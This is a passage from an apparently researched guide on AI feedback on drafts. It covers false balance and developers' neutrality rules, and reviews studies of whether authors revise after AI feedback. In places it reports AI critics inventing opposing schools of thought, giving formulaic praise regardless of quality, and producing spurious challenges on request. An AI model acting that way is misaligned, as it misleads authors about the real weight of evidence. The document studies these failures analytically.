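An AI critic may also invent an opposing school of thought for the sake of balance. For example, it may write that "another school of thought rejects this approach" when the author can find no such school. This claim is harder to check than a fabricated reference because there is no title to search for. The author can ask who belongs to the school and where they argue against the approach.

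Sometimes the opposing view is valid but irrelevant. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions such as whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Some models justified a "no" by appealing to spherical or hyperbolic geometry, in which they don't. That geometry is sound, but a critic who raised it against a school worksheet about triangles on a flat page would be inventing a controversy.

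In the third form, a critic gives equal weight to the case that a draft is good and the case that it is bad, whatever the draft's quality. A critic that always lists four strengths and four weaknesses will pad its review of an excellent draft with trivial faults and praise a hopeless one for its "clear structure". This differs from praise tailored to the author, because anyone who submitted the draft would get the same compliments.

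### Twenty studies against one

Suppose the teacher revises the essay on school hours and adds that teenagers sleep longer when school starts later. Twenty good studies, with 400 pupils each, found an average gain of 30 minutes a night. One weak study followed 25 pupils for a week and found a loss of 10 minutes. (All 21 studies are fictional.) If every pupil counts equally, the average gain is

(8,000 × 30 − 25 × 10) ÷ 8,025 ≈ 29.9 minutes

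If each side counts equally, it is

(30 − 10) ÷ 2 = 10 minutes

The weak study barely changes the first average, but treating it as half of the debate removes two-thirds of the gain. Readers may unknowingly do something like the second calculation. Koehler suggests one possible explanation, that a comment from each side leads people to divide the experts into two camps and move towards the midpoint.

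A bad comment on the essay would be: "Your section on sleep is one-sided. Researchers disagree about whether later starts help, so give the opposing view equal space and let readers decide."

A good criticism would be: "You leave out the one study that found a loss of sleep. Mention it in a sentence and explain that it followed only 25 pupils for a week. Your conclusion can stay as it is."

Both comments identify the same omission, but they differ in how serious they make it sound and in what the teacher would have to do in response. The bad comment is also hard to catch because "researchers disagree" is literally true if one of them does. If the essay had claimed that every study found a gain, the weak study would matter more, but the teacher could fix the claim by changing "every study" to "almost every study".

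The good comment depends on how much evidence supports each side. A model that lacks this information could ask the teacher how many studies found no gain and how large those studies were, which would be more useful than guessing that the sides are equal.

### Hard cases

Whether a school should put pupils' sleep before their parents' working hours is partly a moral question, which counting studies can't settle. The definition of false balance still applies, because positions can differ in the quality of their arguments as well as the amount of evidence for them. A critic can give little space to an objection that attacks a minor point or fails to damage a major one. But if careful people who have examined the arguments still disagree about which are better, nobody is in a good position to call equal treatment false balance.

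*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, on the forum LessWrong, includes a suggestion that models should separate empirical claims from value judgments instead of vaguely presenting both sides. On the question about school hours, the critic could say plainly that later starts lengthen sleep, then explain that the decision depends on how much the school values sleep compared with parents' convenience.

People can disagree about a question even when the evidence isn't evenly balanced. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) assembled questions without a consensus, including "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" People disagree about this largely because of their religious beliefs, not because historians have found equally good evidence on both sides. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may also disagree about whether the question belongs in the collection.

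A minority view is harder to assess because it may be right. Suppose the 20 studies of sleep all relied on pupils' own estimates, while the small study used wrist monitors. If pupils at late-starting schools tend to overestimate their sleep, all 20 studies share the same error, and averaging them won't remove it. The small study would deserve much more attention than a study of 25 pupils normally would. The critic should weigh a position by the strength of its evidence and arguments, to which the number of supporters is only a rough guide.

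Judging the weighting by how things turn out is also unfair. If a critic correctly gives each of 20 unrelated minority views a 5% chance of being true, about one of them will be true. Giving that view little room was still reasonable at the time.

The weight a draft gives a position is how strong the draft makes it seem to the reader, not simply how much space it gets. An essay on why some people believe that the Earth is flat will spend most of its words on flat-earthers, but it isn't false balance, because it doesn't suggest that the shape of the Earth is an open question. A critic who demanded an equal number of pages on the evidence for a round Earth would have misunderstood the subject. If the essay argued that the Earth is flat, however, that evidence would be the main objection to it, and the critic should give it far more attention than any point in the essay's favour.

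### Who sets the weights

Avoiding false balance requires someone to decide which position is weaker. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* accuses Boykoff and Boykoff of essentially making a case for censorship. The institute has a stake in the dispute, since Boykoff and Boykoff's paper had named it as an industry lobby group, but its complaint raises a real difficulty, because people who have wrongly dismissed an opposing view also think they are giving it the weight it deserves.

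One reply is that giving two sides equal weight also requires judgment, because somebody has to choose which two positions, out of many, count as the sides. Equal treatment also helps anyone who can recruit people to dispute a view, since a few of them could get half the coverage. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a leaked 1998 industry proposal to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views on climate and train them in public relations. Its planned measures of success included the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

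Another reply is that a critic can give its reasons. If the feedback cites "twenty studies of 400 pupils against one of 25", the teacher can look up the studies and dispute the count. The teacher can also reject the advice, which makes it very different from censorship.

These replies are less reassuring when the critic is a popular language model. A colleague who underrates a position misleads only the few authors who ask for comments, but a model that makes the same mistake could steer thousands of drafts in the same direction. The more authors rely on the same model, the more important it is that they can see and challenge its reasons.

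### Developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's outline of what appears to be the first version lists "Assume an objective point of view", "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the second version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also includes the objectivity rule, along with one about presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum.

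Objectivity and equal treatment can conflict, and the rules leave room for judgment about when they do. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts selective emphasis on one perspective as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for one side. Under this definition, a model that recognised how weak the sleep study was wouldn't have to give it equal room. But the definition doesn't specify which viewpoints are legitimate. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* makes a similar objection to OpenAI's promise of "important context", since choosing the context can itself be controversial.

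OpenAI has also compared people's rankings of possible answers with a model's rankings based on the Spec. OpenAI concedes that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so the result depends partly on which model interprets it. An AI critic's assessment of a draft under these rules would also depend partly on the model used.

Anthropic uses a constitution to train its Claude models. Near the beginning of *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith reject "hedge-everything" help. Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", and attributes this principle to the constitution.

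Equal rigour wouldn't cause false balance in the comment on sleep, because the critic would check the size and methods of all 21 studies and discover that one of them is weak. Equal depth could cause it if the critic took that to mean giving each side a page. Anthropic states the principle for political viewpoints, and it doesn't fit every factual claim in a draft.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has been even-handed. When Anthropic used GPT-5 to check its own model's grading of 250 prompts, the two models sometimes applied different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An evasive comment on a draft could similarly pass for a balanced one.

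### Covering both sides unequally

An answer can include both sides and still favour one. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) use "argument salience" to mean how much emphasis an answer gives each of its arguments. They asked eight models 28 debate questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and compared the answers with 243 arguments for and against that a professional debater had written.

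They measured which arguments a model included, which it kept when it had only 50 words, and how much of the answer each one took up. When a clause made two arguments at once, they divided its words equally between them:

share of the answer = (words on this argument alone + its part of shared words) ÷ all words

Suppose a 200-word answer about school uniforms has 24 words on bullying alone and an eight-word clause on both bullying and concentration. The clause is split evenly between the two arguments, so the argument about bullying gets (24 + 4) ÷ 200, or 14% of the answer. The researchers also recorded which side came first and whether the model asserted an argument or mentioned it only to reject it.

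By nearly every measure, all eight models favoured libertarian arguments over authoritarian ones on social questions and left-wing arguments over right-wing ones on economic questions. On social questions, 62.5% of answers opened with a libertarian argument. The models dismissed 9.6% of authoritarian opening arguments, compared with 2.0% of libertarian ones. The economic results are less certain because only nine questions had a clear economic side. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which now have successors.

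Unequal emphasis may be justified, though. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan didn't judge whether the arguments were sound, so the favoured ones may sometimes have been better. Still, a comment that mentions both sides may favour one. Authors can check which side comes first, how much space each gets and which arguments are raised only to be dismissed.

A model's neutrality also depends on its task. Radharapu and colleagues tested five models, all now old, on questions without a consensus. The models often called a question debatable when they answered it directly and had that option, but they seldom declared a tie when they compared two short texts arguing for opposite answers. On controversial questions, the share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower in the comparisons than in the direct answers.

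Some of this gap may come from the design. A judge can prefer the better-argued text without having a view on the question, and GPT-4o often took a side when the researchers did not offer the option of calling a question debatable. But the models' habits seem to matter too. In a further test, two models debated a question and a third picked the winner or declared a tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8–11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62–65%, almost regardless of which models had debated.

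Commenting on an essay is more like judging a text than answering a question. A model that gives a carefully neutral answer about capital punishment may therefore be less neutral when it comments on an essay about the topic.

Adas and colleagues found even fewer balanced answers, at 0–11% across topics and models. But their prompts told the models to answer yes or no, so the low rate mainly shows that the models followed instructions. The more revealing prompts asked for reasons to support or challenge the user's stated belief. On the question about triangles, the models gave the answer the prompt called for 75% of the time. This was the textbook answer in half of the prompts and the wrong answer in the other half. Even if the models complied every time in the first half, they gave the wrong answer at least 50% of the time in the second. An author who asks a model to challenge a claim should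 therefore expect it to produce a challenge even when no serious one exists.

### A test with drafts

None of these three studies asked models to comment on drafts. An experiment on draft feedback could borrow from *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026), which examines when a model has good reason to treat two similar cases differently. In one scenario, colleagues repeatedly interrupt an employee in meetings. Han varied the employee's race and, separately, the evidence for a proposed explanation. If the model's account changes with the evidence rather than the employee's race, the difference in treatment may be justified.

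For drafts, researchers could write an essay arguing that a fictional fertiliser increases wheat yields, so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learned in training. They would attach summaries of 21 studies. In one version, 20 studies would support the claim and one would oppose it, while in another the split would be 11 to 10. The essay itself would stay the same. The critic would say how many of ten paragraphs should go to the opposing evidence, and agricultural scientists would answer the same question. The researchers could then calculate

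responsiveness = change in the critic's answer ÷ change in the scientists' answer

Suppose that as the opposing evidence grows, the scientists' answer rises from half a paragraph to five paragraphs, and the critic's rises from four to five. The critic's responsiveness is 1 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.22, which suggests that it calls for balance mostly regardless of the evidence. A critic whose answers followed the evidence would score close to 1, but it could still recommend one paragraph too many every time, so the researchers would also need to compare the answers themselves.

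The same material could test for the other two forms of false balance. If the critic mentioned a school of opponents absent from the summaries, it would have invented that school. The researchers could also damage the essay's reasoning and check whether the proportion of strengths to weaknesses changes, to see whether the critic balances the two regardless of quality. Han found that judge models' scores shifted with their instructions, so people would need to check the classifications. The request to the critic should also be neutral.

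## What authors do with AI feedback and whether drafts improve

Suppose the teacher gets AI feedback that the essay on school hours needs a comparison with schools that kept the old timetable. The teacher may find this comment helpful and still not act on it. Or the teacher may add a paragraph about a neighbouring school, which will improve the essay if the two schools are similar and weaken it if they aren't. Even if the essay improves, the teacher may leave out this kind of comparison in the next one.

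Feedback can succeed in four ways: the author likes it, the author acts on it, the draft improves, or the author becomes a better judge of drafts. A survey can show whether authors like feedback, and version histories can show whether they revise. To find out whether drafts improve, someone has to compare them, preferably without knowing which feedback each author received. Better judgment shows only in later work the author does without help.

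### What authors say about AI feedback

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues had GPT-4, now long superseded, comment on papers by 308 researchers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57.4% of the researchers found the comments helpful and 82.4% found them more useful than at least some human reviews. The gap means that at least a quarter of the researchers preferred the comments to some human reviews without calling them helpful, so the 82.4% may reflect how bad some human reviews are.

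The AAAI conference's survey about its AI reviews provided much more evidence. In it, 53.9% of respondents found the reviews useful and 20.2% did not. The reviews contained no scores and didn't replace any human reviewers. They came from a system built on GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026).

Respondents also rated AI and human reviews on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives the gap between the average ratings on eight of them.

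| Criterion | Better rated | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
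| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

Respondents thus thought the AI reviews were better at finding technical errors but also more likely to contain technical errors of their own. Both could be true if the AI reviews made more technical claims.

The AI reviews seem to have had less effect on decisions than their popularity suggests. Of the reviewers and those supervising them, 13.8% said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Authors were divided on whether the AI reviews raised important points that the human ones had missed, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing. These answers don't show whether authors changed their papers.

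Before the 2026 submission deadline for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, authors could send their papers to a Google tool based on Gemini models, and about 4,500 papers received feedback. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 73.3% of the 869 survey responses called the tool very or mostly helpful. Among authors whose papers had experiments, 31% said the tool had prompted them to run new ones. Among authors of theoretical papers, 35.4% said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

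These are the authors' own reports, and those who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond. Google researchers helped write the account of their own tool. There was no comparison group, and authors often run more experiments just before a deadline anyway. Some of the new experiments may have been unnecessary.

### An experiment with 31,000 preprints

To find out whether feedback causes authors to revise, researchers have to compare authors who received it with similar authors who didn't. Wang, Liang and colleagues made this comparison in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), using 31,020 papers in 150 fields, all posted on the preprint site arXiv in the first half of 2024. They chose about half of the papers at random and emailed the authors a private link to AI feedback, which included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. They didn't contact the other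 papers' authors.

Over the next month, authors who had been sent feedback posted an average of 0.044 revised versions per paper, compared with 0.039 for those who hadn't, a relative increase of 12.55%. If the feedback had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The difference amounts to one additional revision for every 200 papers, or roughly 75 among the 15,542 papers in the feedback group.

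The effect was small partly because few authors revise a preprint in any given month. The average also includes authors who never opened the email. If the email affected only those who read the feedback, then

effect on authors who read it = effect on all authors ÷ share who read it

If a quarter of them read it (an invented figure), the effect on those authors would be 0.005 ÷ 0.25 = 0.02, or one extra revision per 50 papers.

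The increase was 19.9% for papers whose contacted authors all worked in countries where English isn't an official language. It was 18.9% for early-career authors, 20.2% for those with a low h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers) and 26.4% for papers with short reference lists. In the opposite groups, any effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI feedback helps most when authors have little access to other criticism.

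That is plausible, but these four results aren't independent confirmations, because the groups overlap. Early-career researchers usually have a low h-index. Finding a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another also doesn't show that the groups differ. Some established authors may have read the feedback and rightly decided that nothing needed changing.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether the papers got better, because nobody rated the revised versions against the originals. Wang and colleagues used software to compare the two versions and separate changes of substance from changes to language, typos and formatting. Both groups made about the same number of surface changes, but the authors who had been sent feedback made somewhat more substantive ones, for example to passages on ethics or on what was new in the paper. Substantive changes can also make a paper worse.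 The analysis was exploratory, and Wang and colleagues call these increases "directional", meaning they went in the expected direction but weren't firmly established.

Some authors may also have revised just because an email reminded them of their paper. Wang and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, partly because the feedback group used language models more over the following year. Among authors who had shown little sign of using these models before, a detection program estimated that models had written or edited 15.0% of the text in the feedback group's later abstracts and 14.2% in the control group's. But an email showing what a model can do might encourage people to use one even if they ignore its criticisms.

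### Feedback for reviewers

In late 2024, ICLR ran a large experiment that gave AI feedback to reviewers, instead of authors, on the reviews they had written. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews, about half of the total. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, looked for vague comments, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. It sent private suggestions to the reviewers, who could ignore them.

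Of the 18,946 reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison leaves out 3,521 selected reviews that received no suggestions, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Even if none of those were revised, the rate for the whole selected group would still be 22.4%, so the suggestions led to many revisions.

It is less clear how much the reviews improved. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a blog post for the conference, Zou and Thakkar describe this as AI feedback improving reviews in 89% of cases. But all 100 came from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Most recipients of feedback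 didn't revise their reviews, and reviewers adopted only 17.7% of all suggestions.

Reviewers can adopt a suggestion without thinking harder about the paper. One reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested asking how the method could be adapted to other visual tasks and what challenges would arise. The reviewer made the review more specific by pasting in the system's questions word for word.

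In another case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 and a particular dataset. The reviewer may have wanted to know this all along, or may only have wanted to keep the question.

Authors wrote 6% more in reply to reviewers in the feedback group, perhaps because the criticisms were clearer or because there was more to answer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment didn't measure whether the papers improved.

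For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. Several interviewees called the suggestions general or generic, and one said there was "nothing valuable" in them. Another complained that the tool suggested adding detail without explaining how. Survey respondents gave usefulness an average rating of 4.24 on a seven-point scale, barely above the neutral 4.

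Of those surveyed, 78.4% said they had intended to revise, but only 56.9% did. That 56.9% is still more than twice the rate in the full experiment, so respondents were probably unusually engaged. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.

Some interviewees said the tool had made their reviews clearer but still didn't consider it very helpful. One expanded a review from about 200 words to about 250 in response to its suggestions. Chen and colleagues explain that reviewers see their job as judging a paper's originality and rigour, so they placed little value on help with wording, especially after they had finished writing.

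### Trials with student writing

Experiments with students can measure more, because graders can score an essay before and after revision and then set a new task.

*Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) describes a trial in which 70 graduate students revised an argumentative essay after receiving feedback from a teacher, an AI model given a simple prompt, or the same model prompted to reason step by step. The step-by-step feedback was rated higher than the teacher's, but it didn't lead to significantly better revisions. With about 23 students per group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result is a reason not to use the quality of feedback to predict what students will do with it.

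AI feedback may work better when a teacher checks it first. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course. Teaching assistants commented on the essays either alone or with AI suggestions that they could accept, edit or reject. An early version of the tool used GPT-4o, now an old model. The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments about whether an essay met the marking criteria, according to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026).

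In an assignment about a rise in demand for oat milk, one student discussed the effect on the oat milk market but not on the almond milk market. In its suggested comment, the AI asked how the two milks were related from the consumer's point of view. This told the student where to look without revealing that the two are substitutes.

Students whose assistants had AI suggestions wrote better revisions, with an effect size of 0.50. This measure, called Cohen's d, is

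d = difference between the groups' average scores ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A value of 0.50 would move a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 70th. But the two groups did equally well on a test after the revision, so the better essays didn't come with a measurable gain in learning. The AI suggestions followed the marking criteria one by one, which may have made them especially good at raising essay scores. The trial also doesn't show how students would have done with unchecked suggestions.

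An earlier trial by Meyer and colleagues had a similar result with 459 secondary-school pupils learning English. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that pupils who received AI feedback revised their essays slightly better than those who received none (d = 0.19). On a new essay about another topic, the difference was 0.13 and could have been due to chance. That isn't much smaller than 0.19, so the pupils may have kept a small benefit that the trial couldn't confirm.

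The best evidence about students' own judgment comes from Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*. The experiment involved 1,176 first-year science students at four universities. Ates randomly assigned whole classes to one of four kinds of feedback on their written arguments:

- comments from two other students
- comments from GPT-5
- comments from GPT-5 after students had assessed their own drafts
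- a combination of self-assessment, comments from other students and comments from GPT-5, followed by a short note explaining which suggestions the student had accepted or rejected.

Students who went straight to GPT-5's comments improved their drafts more than those who received only other students' comments. At the end of the course, all the students wrote about a new topic under supervision, without AI or the internet. On this task, however, the students who had gone straight to GPT-5's comments did worse than both groups that had assessed their own drafts before seeing the AI's comments.

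Ates cautions that self-assessment also took more time and effort, so the extra practice may explain the advantage. No group did self-assessment alone, so we can't tell how much the AI comments contributed. But authors can easily copy the method by writing down a draft's main weaknesses before asking a model for criticism, then comparing the two.

### What makes feedback more useful

Several methods could make AI feedback more useful, but most of the evidence is about whether people like or adopt the feedback, not whether it improves their drafts.

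The simplest method is to limit the number of criticisms, since longer lists often have lower precision. At ICLR, reviewers who received fewer suggestions adopted a larger share of them. But the experiment didn't vary the number at random, and reviews that needed few suggestions may have come from more conscientious reviewers. It is also easier to adopt both of two suggestions than all of ten.

Another method is to require a quotation for each criticism. The ICLR system had to quote the paper before telling a reviewer that they had misunderstood it, and it rarely made such comments. The rule probably prevented some false corrections but also left some real misunderstandings uncorrected, though Thakkar and colleagues didn't test the system without it. Even so, quotations help the author check each criticism faster.

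Developers can also check feedback automatically before anyone sees it. In the ICLR system, one model removed inaccurate or trivial suggestions. Four tests then checked that the feedback was constructive, was addressed to the reviewer, didn't just repeat the review and had the right format. The system withheld feedback on 829 reviews because it failed these tests twice. But none of the four tests checks whether a suggestion is true.

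There is some evidence that filtering feedback leads to better revisions. *FeedEval* (2026) used an automatic filter to separate good feedback on student essays from bad. Three education experts compared 300 pairs of revised essays and preferred the version based on the good feedback 70.3% of the time. However, a very small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, made the revisions, and it may follow bad advice more readily than a person would. The benefit over unfiltered feedback is also probably smaller, because the comparison was with feedback that the filter had rated as bad.

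The AAAI system checked each paper in five stages, covering matters such as correctness and experiments. It then drafted, criticised and revised a review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that this process found 63.9% of 783 planted errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the separate stages, because the stage designed for each type of error found 61.4% by itself.

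The last steps even lost some correct criticisms. The stage that assessed a paper's importance and its relation to earlier work found 53.2% of the planted errors of that type, but the final reviews mentioned only 44.8%. Self-criticism might still be worthwhile if it removes enough false criticisms, which a recall test can't measure.

Authors also like criticisms that come with a proposed change. In the written comments on the AAAI reviews, the most common praise was that the reviews turned criticisms into practical suggestions for revision. But ready-made wording is easy to paste in without much thought, as one ICLR reviewer did. The economics students improved their essays after receiving comments that were often questions, so a proposed change doesn't have to include the new text. A critic could tell the teacher to compare the exam marks with those of a school that still starts at eight,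 and let the teacher choose a suitable school.

Developers can also train a model on how authors responded to past criticisms. Mun and colleagues did this for GoodPoint, using human reviews of ICLR papers and the authors' replies. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on criticisms that authors had accepted and promised to act on, then trained it to prefer good feedback to bad. Some of the bad examples were good criticisms that another model had altered to make them worse, for instance by removing details or adding a false claim about the paper.

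A separate model predicted which of the new criticisms authors would probably accept and act on. Training raised that share from 8.0% to 14.7%. The much larger GPT-5.2 reached 45.8% without this training.

Mun and colleagues also asked 13 researchers to rate criticisms of their own papers:

| Model | Valid | Researcher would act on it | Helpfulness (average rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 41.5% | 32.3% | 2.25 |
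| Qwen3-8B after training | 58.1% | 40.3% | 2.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.3% | 56.9% | 3.40 |

Training improved all three measures, but only the gain in helpfulness was statistically significant. The trained model also made about six criticisms per paper instead of 21, so authors would have much less to sort through. But an author with access to a larger model would probably get better feedback from it, even if that model had no special training.

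Training on authors' replies also teaches a model to elicit promises, which may not lead to better papers. Mun and colleagues suggest using actual revisions as a signal in future work. That would be better, but a model could still learn to ask for whatever is easiest to change. Experts could instead compare the drafts from before and after revision, without knowing which is which. This would be slower and more expensive, but the model would then learn from whether the draft improved.
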